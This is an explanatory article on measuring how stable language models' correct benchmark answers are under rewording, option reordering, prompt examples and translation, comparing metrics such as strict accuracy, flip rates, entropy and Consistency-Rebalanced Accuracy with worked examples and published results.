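# Robust-accuracy metrics: telling stable correct answers of language models from fragile ones

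## What is a fragile correct answer, and why does ordinary accuracy miss it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT. Each question and its reference answer form one item. Researchers usually give the model every item once, in the wording its author happened to choose, and count the right answers. The share of right answers is the headline accuracy, which benchmarks usually report. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, covers 57 subjects, including law, history and computer science, while GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) points out that such benchmarks fix the wording of each question, whereas in practice people ask for the same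 thing in many ways.

A variant of a test item differs from it in form but should have the same answer. If a model answers the original item correctly but fails on at least one valid variant, its original answer was correct but fragile. Ordinary accuracy misses this because it scores only one reply per item. Robust-accuracy metrics test the model on several variants of each item and count how many of the correct answers stay correct.

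### How a question reaches a model

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One of them is "What happens if an earthworm is cut in half?" In Hugging Face's *truthful qa*, a public copy of the benchmark, the best answer is that the front half may survive, and one of the false answers is that the worm becomes two earthworms.

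In the free-form format, the model writes its own reply, and a person or a second program compares it with the reference answer. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from a list. Lunardi and colleagues show four numbered options and take the number to which the model assigns the highest probability. Free-form grading takes some judgement. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, use another language model as the judge and accept "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. The grading rule also affects what counts as a loss. Lin and colleagues score "No comment" as truthful, while Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, keep a separate label for questions the model does not attempt. If a model answers the earthworm question correctly in one wording and declines in another, both replies are truthful under Lin and colleagues'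 rule, but the second is a lost correct answer under Faghih, Cheng and colleagues' rule.

A prompt is the text a model receives, and it often contains more than the question. It is called few-shot if it opens with a handful of solved examples and zero-shot if it has none. In *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on professional translations of TruthfulQA, the multiple-choice prompt began with six examples, including how a telescope works and where the 1992 Olympics took place. Lin and colleagues use "zero-shot" more loosely, for any test whose prompt contains no examples from TruthfulQA itself, and their default prompt contains trivia questions from elsewhere.

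Chance can also change a model's answer. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and researchers request it by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Random sampling picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a model using random sampling gets the original question right and a rewording wrong. With only one run of each, researchers can't tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

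This is why Lin, Thakur, Faghih and their colleagues all use greedy decoding, which removes most of the chance variation, though apparently not all of it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services can return different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites evidence that accuracy varies by a few points between runs at nominally fixed settings. The effect is largest for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps in which an early divergence can grow. Some models do not offer greedy decoding. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 models rejected or ignored the temperature setting, so a single wrong answer from any of them may be due to chance. For such models, a researcher needs several runs of each wording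 before attributing a changed answer to the wording.

### Four ways to change the form

A researcher can change at least four things about an item without changing its correct answer: the wording, the order of the options, the examples in the prompt, and the language. The earthworm item looks like this under each change. The options come from the benchmark's reference answers.

| What changes | One form | Another form |
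|---|---|---|
| Wording | What happens if an earthworm is cut in half? | What happens if you cut an earthworm in half? |
| Option order | 1. Two earthworms are created. 2. The front half may survive. 3. Both halves regenerate into new earthworms. 4. You get two earthworms. | 1. Two earthworms are created. 2. Both halves regenerate into new earthworms. 3. You get two earthworms. 4. The front half may survive. |
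| Prompt examples | The question follows a solved example about telescopes. | The question follows a solved example about the 1992 Olympics. |
| Language | What happens if an earthworm is cut in half? (English) | Zer gertatzen da lur-zizare bat erditik ebakitzen baduzu? (Basque) |

Calvo Figueras and colleagues use the Basque question to illustrate a weakness of base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. When asked in Basque, all the models answered that cutting the worm creates two new earthworms. If a model answers the question correctly in English but gives a reply like that in Basque, its English answer is fragile.

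Rewording a problem can change a model's answer even when the arithmetic is trivial. Thakur and colleagues give a problem in which apples cost $3, oranges cost $5, and John buys four apples and two oranges, for a total of $22. Qwen3-8B was tested on three rewordings with the same prices and quantities. It answered correctly when the problem was a short story about John's trip to the store. It answered incorrectly when the problem began with "Suppose" and described someone who "were to buy" the fruit, and also when the seller was a grower at a farmers' market.

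That single case is limited evidence. In the same work, Qwen3-8B solves only 48.0% of a GSM8K sample in the original wording, while Faghih and colleagues report 93.2% for the same model on another sample of the benchmark. Both tests used the original wording, so a gap this large must have another cause, probably how each team ran the model, and that cause may also have contributed to the fruit errors.

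### Two models with the same score

In this invented example of the problem with averages, models S and F each answer ten questions using greedy decoding. Each question comes in its original wording (O) and three rewordings (A, B and C). A tick marks a right answer and a cross a wrong one.

| Question | Model S: O A B C | Model F: O A B C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
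| 6 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 7 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 8 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 9 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 10 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| Right answers per wording | 8 8 8 8 | 8 8 8 8 |
| Questions right in all four wordings | 8 | 4 |

Both models have a headline accuracy of 80%. Their mean accuracy over variants is also 80%, since each gives 32 right answers out of 40. Rerunning the whole benchmark in wording A, B or C would again give 80% for both. Yet all eight of S's correct answers stay correct in every wording, while only four of F's do, because its answers to questions 5 to 8 are fragile.

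The averages don't show this because F's losses on some questions cancel its gains on others. Between the original wording and wording C, F loses questions 7 and 8 and gains questions 9 and 10. If *l* is the share of questions a model loses and *g* the share it gains, accuracy changes by *g* − *l*, while the share of questions that switch between right and wrong is *g* + *l*. Here *g* and *l* are both 20%, so accuracy stays the same even though 40% of the questions switch.

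Averaging over more wordings does not help, because a mean depends only on the total number of right answers, and the same total can be spread across the questions in very different ways. If 32 of 40 answers are right, the eight wrong ones might all fall on two questions, leaving eight questions right in every wording, as with S. They might also fall on eight different questions, leaving only two right in every wording. Telling these cases apart requires keeping each question's results together across its wordings and scoring the question as a whole.

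Thakur and colleagues do this by sorting every item into one of four groups: right on every version, wrong on every version, right on the original but wrong on some variant, and wrong on the original but right on some variant. For S the counts, in that order, are 8, 2, 0 and 0. For F they are 4, 0, 4 and 2.

### Cancellation in real results

Real models' losses and gains rarely cancel as neatly as F's do. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that the average score over paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of the original score, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual items changed much more. The small open model Qwen3-1.7B, for example, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and when they took the most frequent label over all wordings of each item, but the two labels differed on 23.1% of the items. Not all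 of these differences are correct answers lost or gained, because "wrong" and "not attempted" are separate labels and a change between them also counts.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues found the same pattern while testing whether machine translation could replace professional translation. They ran the same models on professional and machine translations of TruthfulQA in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. For models trained to follow instructions, the average scores on the two versions differed by no more than one percentage point in any language (69.1% and 69.3% in Catalan, for instance), which suggests that machine translation was good enough for this purpose. But two translations of a question into the same language are also two wordings of it, and on average about 100 of the 817 items received different labels in the two versions. Inspection showed that a synonym had often triggered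 the untruthful answer, and that this happened about equally in the professional and machine versions. Some of the 100 may be grading errors, since a language model assigned the labels and its agreement with human graders was good but well short of perfect.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) examines four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, the tissue samples doctors use to make diagnoses. Rewording the questions did not detectably change any system's accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of items changed answer. This count again includes switches from one wrong answer to another, so it is looser than a count of fragile correct answers. It may still be the more relevant count for a hospital. The paper calls the instability disqualifying in the clinic, where the same case must yield the same diagnosis.

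If swapping a word in the question for a synonym would have made a model answer wrongly, its correct answer looks more like luck than knowledge. Philosophers describe a related requirement, the safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

### Earlier tests of invariance

The idea of changing an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, and then checking that it doesn't, is older than today's chatbots. In a related technique called metamorphic testing, software engineers check whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be, rather than comparing each output with a known correct one. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this idea to language technology with CheckList, a method and tool for testing models. They argued, among other things, that a single aggregate figure makes it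 hard to find where a model fails.

CheckList includes invariance tests, in which the tester changes an input without changing its correct label and expects the same prediction. For example, a program that classifies messages to airlines as positive or negative should not change its classification when the customer wants a flight to Canada instead of Cuba. Google's commercial classifier failed 20.8% of these location tests. A version of the research model RoBERTa with 94.8% accuracy on its standard test failed 6.4% of them.

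An invariance test takes little work to set up because it doesn't need an answer key. But a model can pass it by giving the same wrong answer every time, as Model S would on questions 9 and 10.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to factual knowledge in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They assembled 328 phrasings for 38 kinds of fact, such as which network first broadcast a television series, and had models fill in the blank in sentences like "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". Their consistency measure is the percentage of pairs of phrasings on which a model gives the same answer. A fact with *n* phrasings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four phrasings give six pairs.

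As a baseline, they included a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate, so consistency alone cannot be the goal. They therefore added a measure that credits a fact only if the model gets it right in every phrasing. BERT-large, a well-known model of the time, scored 48.1% with one phrasing per fact and 29.5% under the stricter measure, even though they had made the task easier by limiting the possible answers to a list of candidates. Strict accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly on every variant, now applies essentially the same rule to benchmarks.

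## Which metrics separate stable from fragile answers, and how are they calculated?

Researchers calculate strict accuracy and several other scores from the same grid of ticks and crosses. The grid covers each item's perturbation set, which consists of every variant tested, including the original. In the earlier example, Models S and F each answered four wordings per question.

### Five kinds of accuracy

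Let *N* be the number of items in the benchmark. For each item, let *n* be the number of variants in its perturbation set and *r* the number of those variants that the model answers correctly.

| Metric | Formula | Model S | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | Number of items right in original form, divided by *N* | 80% | 80% |
| Mean accuracy over variants | Sum of *r*/*n* over all items, divided by *N* | 80% | 80% |
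| Majority-vote accuracy | Number of items with *r*/*n* > 1/2, divided by *N* | 80% | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | Number of items with *r* = *n*, divided by *N* | 80% | 40% |
| Any-variant accuracy | Number of items with *r* ≥ 1, divided by *N* | 80% | 100% |

Only the last two rows differ between the models. F's any-variant accuracy is 100% because it gets questions 9 and 10 right in two of the four wordings.

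Majority-vote accuracy is sensitive to how ties are counted and which wordings are included. F answers questions 9 and 10 correctly in exactly half of the wordings, so they fail the more-than-half rule in the table. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*. F would score 100% if ties counted as correct, or if the vote covered only the three rewordings, because it answers every question correctly in at least two of them. S would stay at 80% in both cases, so the fragile model would rank above the stable one.

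Researchers also disagree about how an answer wins the vote. Faghih and colleagues take the most frequent label, even if it covers less than half of the answers. *Maya a1* (2026), which tests a model built to choose among listed options, also requires that no other answer tie for first place. Suppose a model sees a question in six option orders and picks the right option twice and four different wrong options once each. The right option wins under both of these rules but fails the more-than-half rule.

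Faghih and colleagues treat any-variant accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that a model writing its own answer is very unlikely to name the capital of France by luck, so one correct reply is strong evidence that it has the information. This argument does not apply to multiple choice. If each four-option question is shown in four rotations, so that every option appears once in every position, a model that always answers A will be right exactly once per question. Its any-variant accuracy is 100%, although its mean accuracy is 25% and its strict accuracy is zero.

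### Several quantities called the flip rate

Accuracy over variants depends on both how many items a model answers correctly in their original form and how many of those correct answers it loses when the items are varied. Flip rates are meant to isolate the loss. If a model answers *H* items correctly in their original form and fails at least one variant of *L* of them, its any-flip rate is *L*/*H*. The majority-flip rate has the same denominator, but an item counts as flipped only if the most frequent answer over its variants is incorrect.

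F answers eight questions correctly in their original wording. It gets four of them wrong when they are reworded, so its any-flip rate is 50%. Each of those four fails on only one of its three rewordings, so F's majority-flip rate is 0%.

Other definitions drop the condition that the original answer must be right. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, and Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, both count every item whose chosen option changes anywhere across the option orders, and divide by all items. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, does the same for paraphrases. The mismatch rate in Faghih and colleagues compares the label of the original answer with the most frequent label over the paraphrases. For F, these definitions give very different figures:

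| What counts as a flip | Out of | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Right originally, not right on at least one variant (any-flip rate) | Items right originally | 4/8 = 50% |
| Right originally, most frequent answer over the rewordings not right (majority-flip rate) | Items right originally | 0/8 = 0% |
| Answer changes anywhere in the perturbation set | All items | 6/10 = 60% |
| Original label differs from the most frequent label over the rewordings | All items | 2/10 = 20% |
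| Two wordings of the same question get different labels | All pairs of wordings | 20/60 = 33% |

A reported "flip rate" is therefore hard to interpret without a definition. The choice of definition does not always affect how models compare. *PSF-Med* calculated both the any-change rate and the share of disagreeing pairs on 500 questions. The two were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.94) and ranked the models identically. Both measures register every disagreement, but a majority-flip rate leaves most disagreements out, so there is less reason to expect it to agree with them.

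### The link between strict and headline accuracy

If the original belongs to the perturbation set, strict accuracy follows from two of the other figures:

strict accuracy = headline accuracy × (1 − any-flip rate)

Strict accuracy is the share of the *N* items that the model answers correctly both in original form and on every variant. If the model answers *H* items correctly in original form and gets *L* of those wrong on at least one variant, its strict accuracy is (*H* − *L*)/*N*, which equals (*H*/*N*) × (1 − *L*/*H*). For F, this is 80% × (1 − 50%) = 40%.

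Faghih and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GSM8K nearly satisfy the formula. Headline accuracy is 94.0% and the any-flip rate is 25.9%, so the formula gives a strict accuracy of 94.0% × (1 − 0.259) = 69.7%, and they report 70.0%. The majority-flip rate is only 1.9%, because a majority flip requires failures on about half of the roughly eight paraphrases per question, while an any-flip requires just one. Adding paraphrases can lower strict accuracy but never raise it, since each is another chance to fail.

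The remaining 0.3 points probably come from how the metrics treat the original wording. The 25.9% appears to be the share of originally correct questions whose paraphrases get different labels from one another. If a model answers the original correctly and every paraphrase wrongly, the paraphrases all agree, and the rate does not count the loss. This happens on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, where Qwen3-1.7B has a majority-flip rate of 72.7% but a disagreement rate of only 54.5%. If the disagreement rate included the original, it could not be lower than the majority-flip rate. Both rates are very imprecise, since they correspond to 8 and 6 out of only 11 correct answers. The strict figure also seems to leave out the original, so it could include a few questions that the model got wrong in the original wording. That would explain why 70.0% is slightly above the product and not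 below it.

The same work has a larger discrepancy in GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K. A separate table gives 87.2%, which would require an any-flip rate of about 7%. Only the 70.0% figure fits the flip rates. The two tables agree on both factual benchmarks but not on the two mathematical ones, where they must use different paraphrases or scoring.

Accuracy also limits how many items can flip. If an item's answer changes between variants, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so the number of flipping items cannot exceed the number of wrong answers. With *K* variants per item and mean accuracy *A*, the share of items that flip is at most *K*(1 − *A*), a limit that Ok and colleagues call the flip cap. For F, the cap is 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 80%, and the actual share is 60%. A very accurate model must have a low flip rate of this kind. For example, a model with 99% mean accuracy over four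 option orders can flip on at most 4% of items.

### Scores based on option letters

Some studies of option order report how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters A, B, C and D over the whole benchmark. Ok and colleagues show that this kind of score combines two separate quantities. Suppose researchers show each question in every rotation. If the model sticks to one option, its answers land once on each letter, so stable questions cannot make the totals uneven. Only flipping questions can. The standard deviation of the letter shares, which they call the pooled SD, is exactly

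pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

where the flip rate is the share of all items whose answer changes, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the answers to those items.

For example, suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions in all four rotations. The first flips on 20 questions, and on those it answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. The skew is 0.087, and multiplying it by the flip rate of 0.20 gives a bias score (pooled SD) of 0.017. The second flips on only four questions but answers A every time on those. Its skew is 0.433, and multiplying by 0.04 also gives 0.017. The first model has five times as many unstable questions but the same bias score.

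Hanna and Feng report a real case using a related score, the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the right option. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, this score fell from 5.56 to 0.81 percentage points, but the flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model no longer favoured particular positions overall, but it still changed its answer on more than half of the questions.

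### Graded measures

An any-flip rate counts an item that fails in one of fifty reworded variants the same as one that fails in twenty-five. Graded measures distinguish the two by using the share of variants that receive each label. A label can be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", or the answer itself. In the formulas below, *P* is the share of an item's variants with a given label, and Σ is the sum over all labels. Faghih and colleagues calculate all three measures for each item and then average over items.

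| Measure | Formula for one item | Three right, one wrong | Two right, two wrong | Average for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | −(Σ *P* log *P*) / log *n* | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Chance that two random variants get different labels | 1 − Σ *P*² | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share of the most frequent label | Largest *P* | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

S scores 0, 0 and 1 on these metrics, which is perfect stability. GPT-4.1 also looks very stable on them. On GSM8K, its most frequent label covers 94.7% of a question's variants on average. That is compatible with a strict accuracy of 70%, because one bad paraphrase out of eight barely lowers the average.

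Normalised entropy depends on the number of variants, so its values are not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers. It reaches 1 only if every variant gets a different label. If a model gives only two labels and answers a question correctly half the time, the entropy is 0.50 over four variants but only 0.33 over eight, although the model is no more stable.

The formula for two random variants allows the same variant to be drawn twice, which always counts as agreement. Excluding such draws raises F's figure from 0.25 to 0.33, which is the share of disagreeing pairs in the earlier table. The consistency measure of Elazar and colleagues excludes them, as does the consistency rate in *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a framework for testing models under changes of prompt, option order and random seed.

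The share of the most frequent label is the simplest of the three metrics, and *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses it as its main measure. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which tests models on clinical questions in five prompt styles, gives the example of the answers A, B, B, B, A, which score 3/5 = 0.60. It describes 0.2 as maximum inconsistency, but a score that low requires five different answers. The lowest possible score therefore depends on how many answers a question allows. With only two possible answers, five replies cannot score below 0.60.

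The choice of labels can affect the result as much as the formula. The chance that two variants received different labels was 0.23 when Faghih and colleagues labelled Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K answers only as right or wrong, but 0.42 when they treated each wrong number as a separate label.

Two other metrics are based on how much a model's success varies. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of accuracy across three paraphrases of each question and averages it over all questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks. It runs each task several times and calculates a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half of the runs succeed and 1 if all succeed, but it is also 1 if all fail.

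The same work measures robustness to paraphrased prompts by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Because both accuracies are averages, gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so F would score 1.

### Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy

Cavalin and colleagues wanted a single number that starts from headline accuracy and falls if the correct answers are fragile. They calculate it in four steps, shown here for Model F.

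1. For each item, the response consistency is *r*/*n*. Despite its name, this is the share of variants the model gets right, so an item with the same wrong answer throughout scores 0. F's values are 1 on questions 1 to 4, 0.75 on questions 5 to 8, and 0.5 on questions 9 and 10.
2. Bare-Minimum-Consistency Accuracy, or BMCA(*c*), is the share of items whose response consistency is at least *c*. For F, BMCA(0.5) is 100%, BMCA(0.7) is 80% and BMCA(0.8) is 40%. BMCA(1) is strict accuracy, also 40%.
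3. The Consistency Index is 1 − (headline accuracy − BMCA(1)). For F, this is 1 − (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.60.
4. Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy, or CoRA, is headline accuracy times the Consistency Index. For F, this is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

S loses nothing, so its Consistency Index is 1 and its CoRA stays at 0.80.

They applied the method to MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions with five options each. They changed only the options, for instance by shuffling them, replacing a wrong one with "none of the above", or showing the right answer beside a single wrong one. This gave 26 versions of every question. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is strict accuracy divided by headline accuracy.

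| Model | Headline | BMCA(0.5) | BMCA(1) | Consistency Index | CoRA | BMCA(1) / headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 86% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 42% |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 24% |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 29% |

BioMedical Llama3 and MedLlama3 have almost the same headline accuracy, but their CoRA scores are ten points apart, so CoRA reflects a difference in stability that headline accuracy does not. BMCA(0.5) is higher than headline accuracy for every model, partly because many of the altered questions have only two or three options and are easier to guess.

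The Consistency Index is a poor guide to stability because it uses the absolute gap between headline and strict accuracy, which can only be small when a model gets few questions right. A model that got every question wrong would have a Consistency Index of 1. BioMistral scores 0.73 and MedLlama3 only 0.44, although strict accuracy is a similarly small share of headline accuracy for both (29% and 24%).

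CoRA has the same weakness in a milder form. If *h* is headline accuracy, *f* is the any-flip rate and the original belongs to the perturbation set, then CoRA is *h*(1 − *hf*), while strict accuracy is *h*(1 − *f*). Since *h* is at most 1, CoRA is never below strict accuracy, and it penalizes flips least for models with low headline accuracy. Suppose one model answers 25% of questions correctly and stays correct on every variant, while another answers 50% correctly but gets each of those wrong on at least one variant. CoRA is 0.25 for both. Strict accuracy is 25% for the first and zero for the second, so it distinguishes them and is easier to interpret.

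### What "consistent accuracy" can mean

The same metric name can cover different scoring rules. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, train models to give the same answer whatever the order of the options, and they report "consistent accuracy" for two kinds of task. When the model judges which of two responses is better, it must be right in both orders, which is strict accuracy. On four-option questions, they test all 24 orders and require only that the most frequent choice be right, which is majority-vote accuracy. The right option can win that vote with 7 of the 24 answers if the others get 6, 6 and 5, so a question that the model gets wrong in 71% of the orders could still count as correct.

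Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, use the similar term "consistent correctness" for a much stricter rule. They asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Each model answered every question twelve times, three times in each of four request formats, and all twelve answers had to be right.

Their results also show why agreement needs a separate check against the answer key. The test used 93 contracts, with one statement each. Jev, a system that selects from fixed choices, gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 contracts, and 67 of those answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 contracts, and 70 of those were right. Jev was more consistent, but Sonnet had higher strict accuracy by a small margin of three contracts.

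Strong models often repeat the same error when a question is varied. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, with three variants for each of ten kinds of change. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer on every variant. Their counts imply an error rate of about 6% among the highly consistent answers and 34% among the rest, so low consistency is a useful warning sign. But a filter that passed only the highly consistent answers would still let through most of the errors.

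A method can produce stability without any knowledge. Hanna and Feng had models answer without seeing the options, then used a text-matching program to pick the closest option. The order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell sharply. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B, a low-accuracy model and the smallest they tested, had the highest consistency rate across random seeds on two benchmarks. They consider the model that repeats its errors arguably preferable when two models are equally accurate. That may be reasonable for someone who has to anticipate a system's mistakes, but it gives no reason to trust a particular answer.

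In the table below, a consistently wrong model is one that gives the same wrong answer to every variant of most items.

| Metric | What improves the score | What makes no difference to it | Can a consistently wrong model score well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | Right answers to the originals | Answers to all other variants | No |
| Mean accuracy over variants | Right answers to any variants | How the right answers are spread over the items | No |
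| Majority-vote accuracy | Items right on most variants | Failures on a minority of variants | No |
| Strict accuracy | Items right on every variant | Further failures on an item after the first | No |
| Any-variant accuracy | Items right at least once | All failures on those items | No |
| Any-flip rate | Keeping every originally correct answer on all variants | Items wrong in their original form | Yes, if it keeps the few answers it gets right |
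| Majority-flip rate | Keeping originally correct answers on most variants | Items wrong in their original form, and minority failures | Yes, for the same reason |
| Flip rate over all items | The same answer on every variant | Whether that answer is right | Yes |
| Pooled SD of letter shares | An even spread of answers over the letters | Flips that balance out, and correctness | Yes |
| Entropy, chance of different labels, share of the most frequent label | One label covering most variants | Which label it is | Yes |
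| Accuracy on paraphrases divided by accuracy on originals | Similar averages on both | Losses offset by gains | Yes |
| BMCA(*c*) | Items right on at least a share *c* of variants | Failures that leave an item at or above *c* | No |
| Consistency Index | A small gap between headline and strict accuracy | How high the two accuracies are | Yes |
| CoRA | High headline accuracy with a small gap to strict accuracy | Results on items that are wrong in original form and on some other variant | No |

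## How much of a low strict score is mere arithmetic?

Strict accuracy falls as researchers add variants, even if the model does equally well on each one. Suppose a model answers any given variant correctly with probability *p*, and its errors on different variants are independent. The chance of getting all *k* variants of an item right is then *pᵏ*. A model that is right 96% of the time on a single variant would get all seven variants right for only 75% of items.

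| Accuracy on one variant | Strict accuracy, 4 variants | 7 variants | 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 96% | 85% | 75% | 66% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 86% | 55% | 35% | 22% |

This compounding also magnifies small differences between models. Two models with accuracies of 96% and 86% are 10 points apart on a single variant, 30 points apart on four variants and 40 points apart on seven.

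### Sets of different sizes

Strict scores from perturbation sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Faghih and colleagues repeated part of their GSM8K analysis with stricter checks on whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. With one language model as judge, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed. When a second judge also had to agree, the average fell to 7.3 or 4.4, depending on the second judge. If errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy on each paraphrase would have a strict accuracy of about 41% with 8.4 paraphrases, 46% with 7.3 and 63% with 4.4. The whole difference would come from the number of paraphrases, but a reader might blame the low score on the largest set on faulty paraphrases.

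Measures of agreement have the same problem. Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers to a question, so the share of questions with a single consistent answer can only fall or stay the same. Lunardi and colleagues found that this share fell with each paraphrase they added, whether they started from the first paraphrase or the last. They take this orderly decline as a sign that their paraphrases vary the language while keeping the meaning, but the decline would have been just as orderly with faulty paraphrases, so only its size is informative.

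One remedy is to score every item at the same *k*. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* separate runs of a task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* runs succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. The same calculation works for variants. If a model gets seven of an item's eight variants right, 35 of the 70 possible sets of four variants contain only right answers, so the item scores 0.5 at *k* = 4. An item with four variants, all answered correctly, scores 1.

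This estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than *k* successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, therefore uses (*c*/*n*)*ᵏ* instead. For a task with 19 successes, the first formula gives 0 at *k* = 20 and the second gives 36%. But the second formula is biased and tends to overstate the true rate. Neither formula corrects for differences in difficulty. If a strict filter mostly removes awkward paraphrases, the remaining paraphrases will be easier at any *k*.

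### Why real scores are higher than the formula predicts

In practice, errors on variants of the same item are not independent. In Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K test, GPT-4.1 has a mean accuracy of 89.7% over paraphrases. With about 8.4 paraphrases per question, independent errors would give a strict accuracy of around 40%, but the actual figure is 70.0%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the test, independent errors would give about 1%, but the actual figure is 22.2%.

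The formula fails because some questions are harder for a model than others. Suppose a model has a mean accuracy of 90% over seven variants. If it has a 90% chance on every question, its strict accuracy will be 48%. If it always answers nine questions out of ten correctly and always fails the tenth, its strict accuracy will be 90%. When the chance of success varies between questions but errors are otherwise independent, strict accuracy is at least *pᵏ*, where *p* is the mean accuracy and *k* is the number of variants. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of the chances' *k*th powers is at least the *k*th power of their average.

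The invented Models S and F both average 80% over four wordings. F's strict accuracy of 40% is close to the 41% (0.8⁴) that random errors would give, while S's 80% is the highest possible with that average.

### The shuffling test in FormInv

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested how much of the difference between models' strict scores comes from compounding. They chose 103 theorems from Mathlib, a mathematics library written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean verified the original statements, so the answer key for those is reliable.

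GPT-4o then wrote rewordings from eight families, which change synonyms, quantifiers (such as "every"), active or passive voice, notation, logical connectives, the order of a comparison, the use of a defined term or mathematical vocabulary. Computer algebra and human reviewers checked many of the rewordings, but Lean verified none of them, and a later audit removed some faulty ones. Nine models judged each version true or false. GPT-4o, for example, accepted that every natural number divides zero but denied that zero has every natural number as a divisor.

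The main test used 50 of the theorems, in 366 versions. DeepSeek V3 had a mean accuracy of 96.4% and a strict accuracy of 82%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 86.0% and 50%. The gap between the two models was 10.4 points in mean accuracy and 32 points in strict accuracy.

To see what compounding alone would produce, Thomas and Thomas used a permutation test:

1. List a model's right and wrong results on all versions of all theorems.
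2. Shuffle the results and deal them back out, so that the model keeps its overall accuracy and each theorem keeps its number of versions.
3. Recalculate strict accuracy.
4. Repeat 10,000 times to find the strict accuracy that would be typical if errors had nothing to do with the theorem.

For both Model S and Model F, this shuffling gives an average strict accuracy of 39%. S's actual score is 41 points above this baseline, and F's is about equal to it.

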